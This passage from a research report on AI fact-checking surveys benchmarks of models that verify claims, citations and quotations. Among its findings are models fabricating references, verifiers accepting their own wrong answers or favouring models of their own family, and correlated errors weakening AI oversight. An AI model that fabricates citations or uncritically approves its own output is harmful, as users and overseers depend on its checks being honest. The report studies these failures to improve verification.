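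The researchers then hid the evidence in filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested four text lengths, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and placed the evidence at 11 points from beginning to end. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came first or last, and it tended to fall as the text grew longer.

On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right 62% of the time from memory and 82% with the evidence alone. With the same evidence in the middle of the longest text, it was right only 52% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Retrieving far too much text would therefore have left it less accurate than not searching at all. The newer and larger Qwen3-32B barely had this problem, scoring between 76% and 83% on the same claims with the evidence in the middle. The test used irrelevant text on unrelated subjects such as llamas, so real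 search results may be harder, because their irrelevant pages are about the same subject as the claim.

Leading models of late 2026 still don't always keep to a source they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) quotes October results for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When summarising documents they were given, these models added unsupported content at rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed least from memory, had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evidently, a model that guesses less from memory doesn't necessarily keep closer to a source. These figures are for summarising, though, and a model could be better at judging whether a document supports a sentence.

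Direct tests of that skill give mixed results. *Beyond Verdicts* (August 2026) tested models on false scientific claims, giving them the study each claim cited. GPT-5 labelled 33% of the claims "Incorrect" with a basic prompt and 75% with detailed fact-checking instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 never got above 45%. With the detailed instructions it gave the same answers every time, so asking it again would not have helped. Because every claim was false, the detailed instructions may have improved GPT-5's judgement or may just have made it more likely to label any claim "Incorrect".

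*SciTrue* (September 2026) is much more encouraging. A group of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.2 out of 100 on scientific claims when given the evidence. The *SciTrue* system then came first or joint first in all four categories of an official test on unseen claims. It took advantage of the claims coming in pairs, which an editor checking an ordinary report couldn't do. Even so, the strongest models can compare a claim with well-chosen evidence very accurately, at least on some tasks.

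### What a search cannot find

Better models are less likely to lack a fact or lose it in a long text, and search lets them check events that happened after their training, though the evidence still has to be online. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checkers could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share they found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable.

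The figures in *LLMPEDIA* don't establish its conclusion that the model did not make more false claims about obscure subjects. More than 40% of the claims about the most obscure subjects had no verdict, and any number of those could be false. Checking claims against sources works worst where a model's memory is probably also least reliable, because both depend on how much people have written about the subject.

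In May 2026, the WIRED fact-checker Meghan Herbst gave her old hiring test to four free chatbots. They outlined a plan for checking the text but didn't carry it out. A paid model with search would probably have done some of the plan, as Caulfield's did with the Nobel claim, but it could not have done any step that required a phone call unless someone had given it a way to make one. Herbst also quoted error rates for chatbots, but these come partly from 2024 and 2025 models and are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

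In Full Fact's test, several chatbots relied on reporters' work, giving the right answer only after a reporter had investigated the claim and published the result. No such result exists for a claim in an unpublished article, and the only evidence may be someone's memory, as it was for the balloon story. A model with an email account could write to a witness or a press office, but no model contacted anyone in these tests.

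## Checking citations: existence and support

A citation shortens the verifier's search because it names the document that should contain the evidence. The verifier has to check that the cited work exists, that the reference gives its details correctly, and that the work supports the sentence that cites it. A program can do most of the first two checks by comparing the reference with a library database, but a person or a model has to read the work to do the third.

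Models that write references from memory often cite real papers that don't support the claim. They also cite papers that don't exist. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. They then searched four databases for each title. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that doesn't exist. The rate was 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the references it did give were fake.

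When models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Usually the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real, identifiable paper in about 77% of their answers, but Opus got every detail right in 55% of its answers and Sonnet in only 20%. Topaz and colleagues suggest fetching the full record from a database instead of letting the model fill it in, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a tool that does this. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages, so a reference with every detail correct could still have been a quotation error.

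### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references are much rarer in published papers, where people choose many of the references and check some of them. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. It found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, although three to five reviewers had read each paper (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026)). At the main computational linguistics conferences, the number of papers with fabricated references rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025 (*HalluCitation Matters* (2026)).

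Topaz also led an audit of 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. A program compared each reference with the database record for its identifier and, if the titles didn't match, searched four databases for the cited title. It found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread over 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in 2026 up to 18 February. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

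The true number is probably higher. The program's flags were right 91% of the time, but Practical Neurology points out that the researchers didn't measure how many fabricated references it missed. The program also skipped references without an identifier, leaving more than a fifth of the 125.6 million references reported in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) unchecked.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references by title, which doesn't depend on identifiers. They then measured how much the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 0.39% on arXiv (both preprint servers), and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central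 that month, twice as many as the other audit found in three years.

Zhao and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because they accepted misspelt titles as genuine. But their method also counts titles that have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons, such as databases not yet having added the newest papers. The true figure may lie between those of the two audits.

An editor can't find fabricated references by looking for obviously bad papers, because most affected papers have only one or two, usually in the correct format and with plausible authors. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints through to publication and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references were real works with mismatched details or acceptable variations, and identified only 30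 fabricated ones. A useful verifier therefore has to distinguish a few fabricated references from many real ones that look suspicious.

### Detection rates and false alarms on HALLMARK

HALLMARK, a 2026 test by Kim and colleagues, measures how well verifiers tell genuine references from faulty ones. It has 1,036 genuine references, nearly all to machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and 1,490 faulty ones of 14 types. Some faulty references describe a work that doesn't exist. Others alter a real one, for example by giving it another paper's authors, a conference where it never appeared, or a DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication) that leads nowhere. One hard example changes the title "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want". The researchers made most of the faulty references, but 108 come from real incidents.

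The table gives results for 1,119 of the references. All the models worked from memory. The Claude results are from September 2026 and the rest are from May. The last column gives the precision of flags, assuming 2% of references are faulty.

| Verifier | Detection rate | Genuine references flagged | Precision of flags at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup, no model | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
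| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 53% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 55% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 62% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

Nearly all the models caught crude fakes, such as placeholder authors, but had trouble with swapped authors and slightly altered titles. GPT-5.1 caught all the references that named an invented conference but only 45% of the references with swapped authors. General knowledge is enough to recognise an unlikely conference, whereas spotting the wrong authors requires remembering who wrote the paper.

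These rates can change even when the model's name stays the same. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 75% of the faulty references and flagged 7% of the genuine ones. In September, with the same prompt and references, it caught 91% and flagged 15%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the service that runs the model. If 2% of references were faulty, the share of its flags that were correct would have fallen from about 18% to 11%. The wording of the prompt also affects these rates. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt lowered GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58% to 21%, but also lowered its detection rate from 91% to 72%.

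### One flag in nine

Suppose an editor asks Claude Opus 4.7 to check 1,000 references, 20 of which are fabricated. At the September rates of 90.6% for catching fabricated references and 15.4% for wrongly flagging genuine ones, the model catches about 18 of the 20, misses two, and flags about 151 of the 980 genuine references. Only about one in nine of the 169 flags is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, the editor spends about 14 hours finding the 18 fabricated references.

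The 2% base rate is an estimate, and it looks high for published work. Zhao and Wang's team estimated a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, at which only one flag in 64 would be correct. But 2% is far too low for a reference list that a model wrote from memory. Topaz and colleagues found that 35% of the references in answers from 2026 models were fabricated, and at that rate about three flags in four would be correct. The same verifier could therefore be very useful to an author checking a model's draft but nearly useless to a journal screening every submission.

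Kim and colleagues similarly recommend a verifier with few false alarms when a conference has limited time to review flagged references. They recommend one with a high detection rate when missing a fake is much worse than a false alarm, or when many references are likely to be fake.

### Why database lookups raised false alarms

Looking papers up means the verifier doesn't have to remember them, but it can also lead the verifier to flag more genuine references. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of genuine references it flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a checking program that queries databases, the share it flagged rose from 13% to 43%.

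The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. No database lists every paper, so this rule flags many genuine ones. To isolate the effect, the researchers looked up every title in the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, then applied three fixed rules without a model.

| Rule | Detection rate | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
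| Flag if at least two lack it | 42% | 20% |
| Flag if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The difference in false alarms is so large because a genuine paper is much more likely to be missing from at least one database than from all three. If each database lacked 35% of genuine papers, independently of the others, 73% of papers would be missing from at least one but only 4% from all three.

The strictest rule misses three quarters of the faulty references because many of them have a real title. All three databases still find the paper when the reference gives the wrong authors or conference, so the verifier also has to compare the rest of the reference with the record it finds. The program bibtex-updater does this and caught 82% of the faulty references while flagging only 5% of the genuine ones.

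A failed lookup can also look like a missing paper. In a separate audit of AI research agents, the first pass of *OpenBioRQ* (2026) counted lookups that hit temporary connection limits as missing records, which inflated its count of fabricated references more than tenfold. The corrected version retried those lookups and counted only records that were actually empty.

Some references can't be classified as real or fake even when the databases respond. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, had older models write 17,443 references and compared them with two databases. Depending on the model and prompt, 36% to 61% of the references only partly matched a record and were labeled "unresolved". When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, they found 16 fabricated and 4 real but still couldn't settle the other 15, so a verifier that had to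 choose between real and fake would often have been wrong.

### Recent papers

A model that checks references from memory has particular trouble with papers published after its training data ends. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each wrongly flagged 76% of them, compared with 41% and 15% of the older papers, respectively. Many models evidently treat a paper they don't recognise as suspicious. GPT-5.1 flagged 99% of the 2025 papers, while GPT-5.4, whose training data ends about 11 months later, flagged 57%.

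Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged no more of the recent papers than of the older ones, perhaps because they had seen the recent ones in training. But Opus accepted 84% of the recent papers whose authors it couldn't name, so it may also be less likely to treat an unfamiliar paper as fake. In a test on biomedical papers from 2026, each of the eleven models, including these two, flagged about 95% or more of the genuine papers. In 89% of these false alarms, the stated reason was that the date was in the future.

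Telling models that their knowledge has a cutoff, and that they may answer "uncertain", helped some more than others. GPT-5.1 stopped flagging genuine recent papers, but only because it declined to judge 94% of the recent references. It also declined on 53% of the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined on 49% of the recent references and 9% of the old ones, and its false alarms on the references it did judge fell by half. A database lookup is a better remedy, although databases can take weeks or months to add a new paper.

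### A database check followed by a model

The best results came from using bibtex-updater first and a model second. The program compares each reference with several databases and confirms it, flags it or leaves it unsettled. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references. The other 237 went to a model, which could do up to five lookups for each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this *cascade* caught 99% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. References that neither stage could settle were counted as flagged. If 2% of references were faulty, about one flag in three would be right.

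The cascade does better than a model with lookups because most of the genuine references never reach the model, so it can't flag them. The model also can't overrule the program. In another test, Kim and colleagues put the program's findings in GPT-5.1's prompt and let the model decide. The program alone had caught 98.5% of the references with swapped authors, but the model caught only 48%, often dismissing a mismatch as a quirk of the database.

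One of the researchers wrote bibtex-updater, and its development overlapped with the benchmark's design. Some of the program's checks closely match the kinds of error in the benchmark. The researchers therefore leave the program and the cascade out of their ranking and treat the results as an upper bound.

A test on biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023 suggests that this caution is justified. The program couldn't settle 71% of the genuine references. The cascade still caught 97.5% of the faulty ones, but its false alarm rate rose to 19%. If 2% of references were faulty, about one flag in ten would be right, slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.7 managed from memory on the machine learning papers. The division of labour may still be a good idea, but its advantage depends on how well the first stage suits the field.

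### What counts as a fabricated citation

In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the reference describes a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out several authors. A reader could still find the work, so an editor may want to correct such a reference without accusing anyone of inventing it.

Kim and colleagues rescored 20 verifiers on a separate set of references to see how much this matters. They used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which accounts for both kinds of mistake and is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing.

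| Treatment of real works with wrong details | Cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging them is correct | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Left out of the test | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Flagging them is a false alarm | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The cascade flags nearly all of these references, which helps it under the first definition and hurts it under the third, where bibtex-updater ranks first. Sixteen of the 20 verifiers change rank between those two definitions.

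Machine learning conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Under ICML's 2026 instructions, a reference counts only if no document has a title close to the one given, and swapped authors are explicitly excluded. ICLR also counts references with egregiously wrong details. It rejected papers over confirmed cases in 2026 and reported that its automatic checker had raised many false alarms. A copy editor would want all 14 kinds of error flagged, but a conference that rejects papers over fabricated references has good reason to use the narrower definition.

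### Whether the source supports the sentence

When a report's references are real, checking their existence and details can miss most of the bad citations. *OpenBioRQ* audited 4,863 citations from AI agents that research biomedical questions. About 35 identifiers, or 0.7%, were fabricated, mostly clinical trial numbers that one model, GLM-5.1, had given from memory. But among the citations to real records, the audit's main judge found that 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. At those rates, a perfect existence check of 1,000 citations would catch the 7 with fabricated identifiers and miss about 158 that point to the wrong paper, so it would find about 4% of the bad citations.

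One way to make support easier to check is to have the model quote the passage it relies on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions. Each model received sections of medical guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. The researchers then checked the answers in stages:

1. A model picked out the sentences that made clinical claims.
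2. A program checked that each claim had a citation.
3. The program looked for the quoted words in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. A model judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. It saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline.

The researchers also searched the guideline sections for better quotations when the model's own were insufficient. The last column of the table includes the claims they could support this way.

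| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Most of the larger models quoted accurately, but their quotations often left out part of what the claim said. For example, a model might write that adults with diabetes aged 40 to 75 should take a certain drug, but quote only the words recommending the drug, so the reader can't tell from the quotation whom the recommendation covers. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 37% to 85% after the search, so the guidelines supported most of its claims and its main fault was choosing poor quotations.

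A program can check a quotation against its source quickly and reliably if the text is available, because it only has to compare the words. This check could have caught the two quotations in Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* that weren't in the psychologist's book. But it can't detect a genuine quotation that misleads. For example, if the sentence after a quoted passage in a guideline makes an exception for pregnant women, the judge in stage 4 isn't given that exception and may accept a claim that the full guideline contradicts. A verifier needs the surrounding text as well as the quotation to catch this kind of error.

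Citation support can look worse when measured per answer than per claim. SourceCheckup (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, audited the web sources that models give for medical questions and, using a model as judge, found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. If an answer makes ten claims, and each independently has a 93% chance of being supported, about half of such answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. The rate per claim is therefore more useful to an editor who wants to know how many sentences need work.

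Papers written by people have the same problem, and about 17% of quotations in medicine are wrong. *The handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought* (Schneider, 2025) describes work on detecting these errors automatically. Schneider's group labelled biomedical citations for accuracy, then turned to large language models and presented that later work in September 2025. GPT-5 detected 33% to 75% of the false scientific claims in *Beyond Verdicts*, which is a rough guide to what models can do but doesn't show how many correct citations a model would flag as wrong.

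Flags for quotation errors would be more useful than flags for fabricated references because quotation errors are more common. If a verifier caught 90.6% of the quotation errors in medical papers and flagged 15.4% of the correct quotations, about 54% of its flags would be correct, compared with 11% in the example of 1,000 references. But judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than matching a title, so a verifier may not reach those rates.

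### Support from a work that was not the source

A citation can support a claim even if the writer took the claim from another source. A researcher may learn about a study from a review article and then cite only the study. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* calls this an invisible triangular citation and warns that it can spread distorted accounts of the original work. Comparing the claim with the study will expose the error if the review misreported it, but if the review was accurate, the citation will pass whether or not the writer read the study.

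A model can do something similar by writing a sentence from memory and then looking for a paper to attach to it. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested had to work in this order, because the passage already existed and only the reference was missing. Models asked for references also tend to give famous papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study of 274,000 references written by GPT-4o, in which about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. A famous paper may well support the sentence even if the model learned the fact elsewhere.

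Whether a writer looks for evidence before or after deciding what to say matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a claim is false, 20 independent studies have tested it, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly supporting it. The chance that at least one study supports the claim is then 64%. A writer who looks for a citation after deciding what to say can cite that study and ignore the rest. A verifier that reads only the cited study will correctly find that it supports the claim, and the false claim will pass.

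To catch this, the verifier has to look for evidence against the claim or find out how the writer arrived at it. Magazine checkers find out by asking for the writer's notes. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a log of its searches and the pages it opened. If the agent opened the cited paper only after writing the sentence, the paper can't have been its source in that session. Even if it opened the paper earlier, it may have written the sentence from memory.

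## A model checking its own errors

A verifier can be accurate on average and still miss many of one generator's errors. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and a verifier working from memory gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000. The verifier misses about 10 of the generator's errors if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, but 50 if half of its wrong verdicts fall on claims the generator got wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90% in both cases.

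### Why a generator and a verifier may fail together

Two models trained on the same text can learn the same false claim, such as the one about coffee that Der Spiegel had printed 29 times. They can also lack the same fact, which leaves the verifier with nothing to check a plausible error against. A verifier may favor text that it finds easy to predict, and few texts are easier for it to predict than its own. Seeing the proposed answer may also make the verifier more likely to agree with it.

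These causes need different remedies, so it would help to know which one applies. An experiment could have several models write answers, have each model judge all the answers, including its own, and then change one factor at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same false claim in the training data | Train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in that claim | Only the copy that saw the claim accepts it |
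| Same missing knowledge | Give the verifier the missing fact | It flags the error |
| Familiar wording | Have an unrelated model reword the error without changing its meaning | It accepts the error less often |
| Anchoring | Ask the question without showing the answer | It gives the right answer |

The experiment needs true claims as well as errors. Otherwise, a change that made the verifier flag every claim would look like an improvement. Several studies have tried parts of this design, with verifiers that range from the generator itself to models from other companies.

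### The same error from the model and from the user

A model can check its work by continuing its answer, without starting a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models notice errors when they do this. Each test placed the same error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the model's own answer, which it could then continue, or in the user's message. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 problems with errors that models had actually made.

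Write *P*<sub>own</sub> for the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error of its own, and *P*<sub>user</sub> for the share after the same error from the user. Tsui measured the shortfall

$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for models' tendency to recover from their own errors less often than from the user's. The shortfall is relative, so a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a shortfall of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a shortfall of 41.4%. Missing knowledge can't explain the shortfall, because the models could catch many of these errors when the user made them.

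Tsui attributes models' shortfall in correcting their own errors, compared with a user's, to training. Most example answers in common training sets contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while two large sets written by reasoning models contain many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the shortfall by 89.3%, and training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Models that reason at length before answering had little or no shortfall, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Leading models now work this way, so the 64.5% shortfall is probably a poor guide to how they perform.

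The result for models' natural errors is more relevant to fact-checking. Tsui took mathematical and factual errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a text in a separate session, so that the model treats its own writing as external, and cites the 64.5% figure in support. Given the results for natural errors, a new session alone may achieve much less.

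### Small models checking medical answers

Jin and colleagues tested whether models could judge their own answers in a new session. Six open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, first answered questions about medical images from five datasets. The questions asked, for example, what disease a scan showed or where in the body a finding was. In the new session, each model saw the image, the question and its proposed answer. The models accepted an average of 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong. Missed errors were more common than false alarms in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

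A verifier that accepts almost everything will accept its own errors too, so Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge the wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. From 122,364 judgements, they estimated how much the *odds* of acceptance (the number of errors accepted for each one flagged) rose when the error was the verifier's own. They adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient and some generators making more plausible errors.

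| Verifier | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio, own errors against others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 |

If a verifier accepted 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean about 93%.

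*Self-preference*, a general tendency to favour one's own output, could produce the same pattern. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. The difference of about 7 points suggests that self-preference isn't the whole explanation, but this difference varied greatly between models. It was 26 points for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and MedGemma, and minus 7 for Phi-4. Even the 10 points for right answers may not be favouritism, because a model that gave the right answer is more likely to recognise it than a model that didn't.

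### Hiding the answer and supplying a fact

Anchoring does not seem to have caused most of the missed errors, because a model that solved the problem again without seeing the first answer rarely got it right. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. When Jin and colleagues rescored 1,503 wrong answers, they found that solving the problem again had corrected only 8.3%.

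Anchoring still had some effect. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had accepted an answer but given a different one when the first was hidden. When they showed it each answer in turn, Phi-4 accepted both in 73% of cases, including 63 of the 68 in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no". Phi-4 had already contradicted itself in all of these cases, so the rates would be lower for questions in general. The results still show that a verifier can accept whichever answer it sees without having a stable answer of its own.

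Another test gave five of the models a missing fact. They had to judge, for example, whether the centre of a marked area was left or right of the middle of the image. Without help, they were right in 48% of attempts. Telling them the centre's horizontal position, which settles the question, raised this to 57%, while telling them its vertical position lowered it to 44%. These small models often failed to apply the useful fact.

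### An observation that could refute the answer

Jin and colleagues used these findings to design MirageCheck, which rechecks answers the verifier has accepted. For example, it might recheck the answer "the left lung" to a question about where a mass is.

1. *Contrast.* The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer, and says "the right lung". It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, such as "On which side of the chest is the mass?"
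2. *Measure.* In a new session, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. *Bind.* The model receives this observation and both answers in random order, without being told which was the original. It picks the one that the observation supports. If this is the rival answer, the system withdraws its acceptance.

The second answer only helps to find a question whose answer could prove the first one wrong. It doesn't count as a vote against the first. A magazine checker can do something similar by asking "What year did your father run for Parliament?" instead of "Was it 1950?", which invites a yes.

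The share of wrong answers accepted fell for all six models, from an average of 71% to 45%. The paper also reports a different average for the new share, 40%. Balanced accuracy rose from about 55% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method averaged 9.17 model calls per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted them.

MirageCheck also raised more false alarms. On one dataset, the share of errors it missed fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, but the share of right answers flagged rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. The detection rate and the false alarm rate both roughly doubled, so the flags were hardly more precise. If 10% of answers were wrong, about 17% of the flagged answers would be wrong with either method. MirageCheck still did much better than flagging the same number of previously accepted answers at random, which reduced missed errors only to 66.3%. It would suit a hospital that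 wants to catch more errors and can pay for someone to review the extra flags.

### Five rounds of feedback

Developers often return a verifier's verdict to the generator so it can try again. Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds on 200 questions for each combination of model and dataset, giving the generator both the verdict and the verifier's explanation. With ordinary verification, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 67% to 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were right.

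The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. It included the verifier's verdict, followed by a request for a "corrected answer", which could lead the model to change an answer that was already right.

With MirageCheck as the verifier, accuracy ended at 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 88% to 43%, although it rose for MedGemma on three of the five datasets. The better verifier therefore stopped the process from making answers worse, but after five rounds of checking and rewriting, they were no more accurate than the first attempt.

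### Text and stronger models

A leading model of late 2026 would probably accept fewer than 71% of the errors in a report. Jin and colleagues tested small models on a hard visual task and deliberately gave the verifier no outside evidence. For the five models they compared, missed errors were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on general ones. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, caught 91% of the faulty references in the HALLMARK test.

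The result for solving the problem again probably carries over better. A model that misremembers a date may well misremember it in a new session too. Jin and colleagues mention Chain-of-Verification, a 2024 method for text in which a model writes questions about its draft and answers each in a separate session. This reduces anchoring, but a model answering from memory can't supply a fact it never learned. Opening a source and noting the date it gives before looking at the claim would be closer to MirageCheck's observation.

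Evidence about a strong model checking its own writing is scarce. OpenAI's code reviewer seemed only slightly less effective on the model's own code than on code written by people, but that comparison leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed.

### Judges that resemble the generator

Using a different model as the verifier prevents a model from favoring its own answers, but the two models may still make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are with a version of Cohen's kappa. It compares the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question with the probability expected for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree on about 65% of them. If they agree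 on 80%, the score is 0.42. Choosing the same wrong option raises the score, while choosing different wrong options counts as disagreement.

Nine models judged, from memory, whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were right. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

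Similar models also tend to be similarly accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. The correlation between similarity and score weakened but remained for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. A judge that accepts the errors it would have made itself would produce this correlation, even if style had no effect on its scores.

They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that continues, a user who replaces both generator and verifier with better models will see fewer errors, but the verifier may catch a smaller share of them. Adding verifiers from other companies would also help less than if their errors were independent. The trend was observed in models released by early 2025, and part of it could be due to faulty answer keys. When a key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer,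 and the test will count this as a shared mistake.

### Same-family preference and familiar wording

A judge may also favour models from its own family even when their answers are no better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues studied this in *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) with four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts and saw each pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. The answers came from a smaller or larger model in the judge's family or from another family, never from the judge itself.

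Awuni and colleagues measured whether judge models favour their own family by comparing how often one family's answers won under different judges. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with a Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% with the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was positive for all four families and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing how often a judge picked its own family's answers with how often it picked other families' answers was misleading because it also reflected answer quality. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

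The researchers also had two people judge 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The effect did not shrink when the researchers controlled for the judges' preferences on the pairs where both agreed. The judges agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

Familiar wording may account for much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability in same-family answers as in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. But something else could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more appealing, so the reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would change the text's predictability while keeping its quality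 the same.

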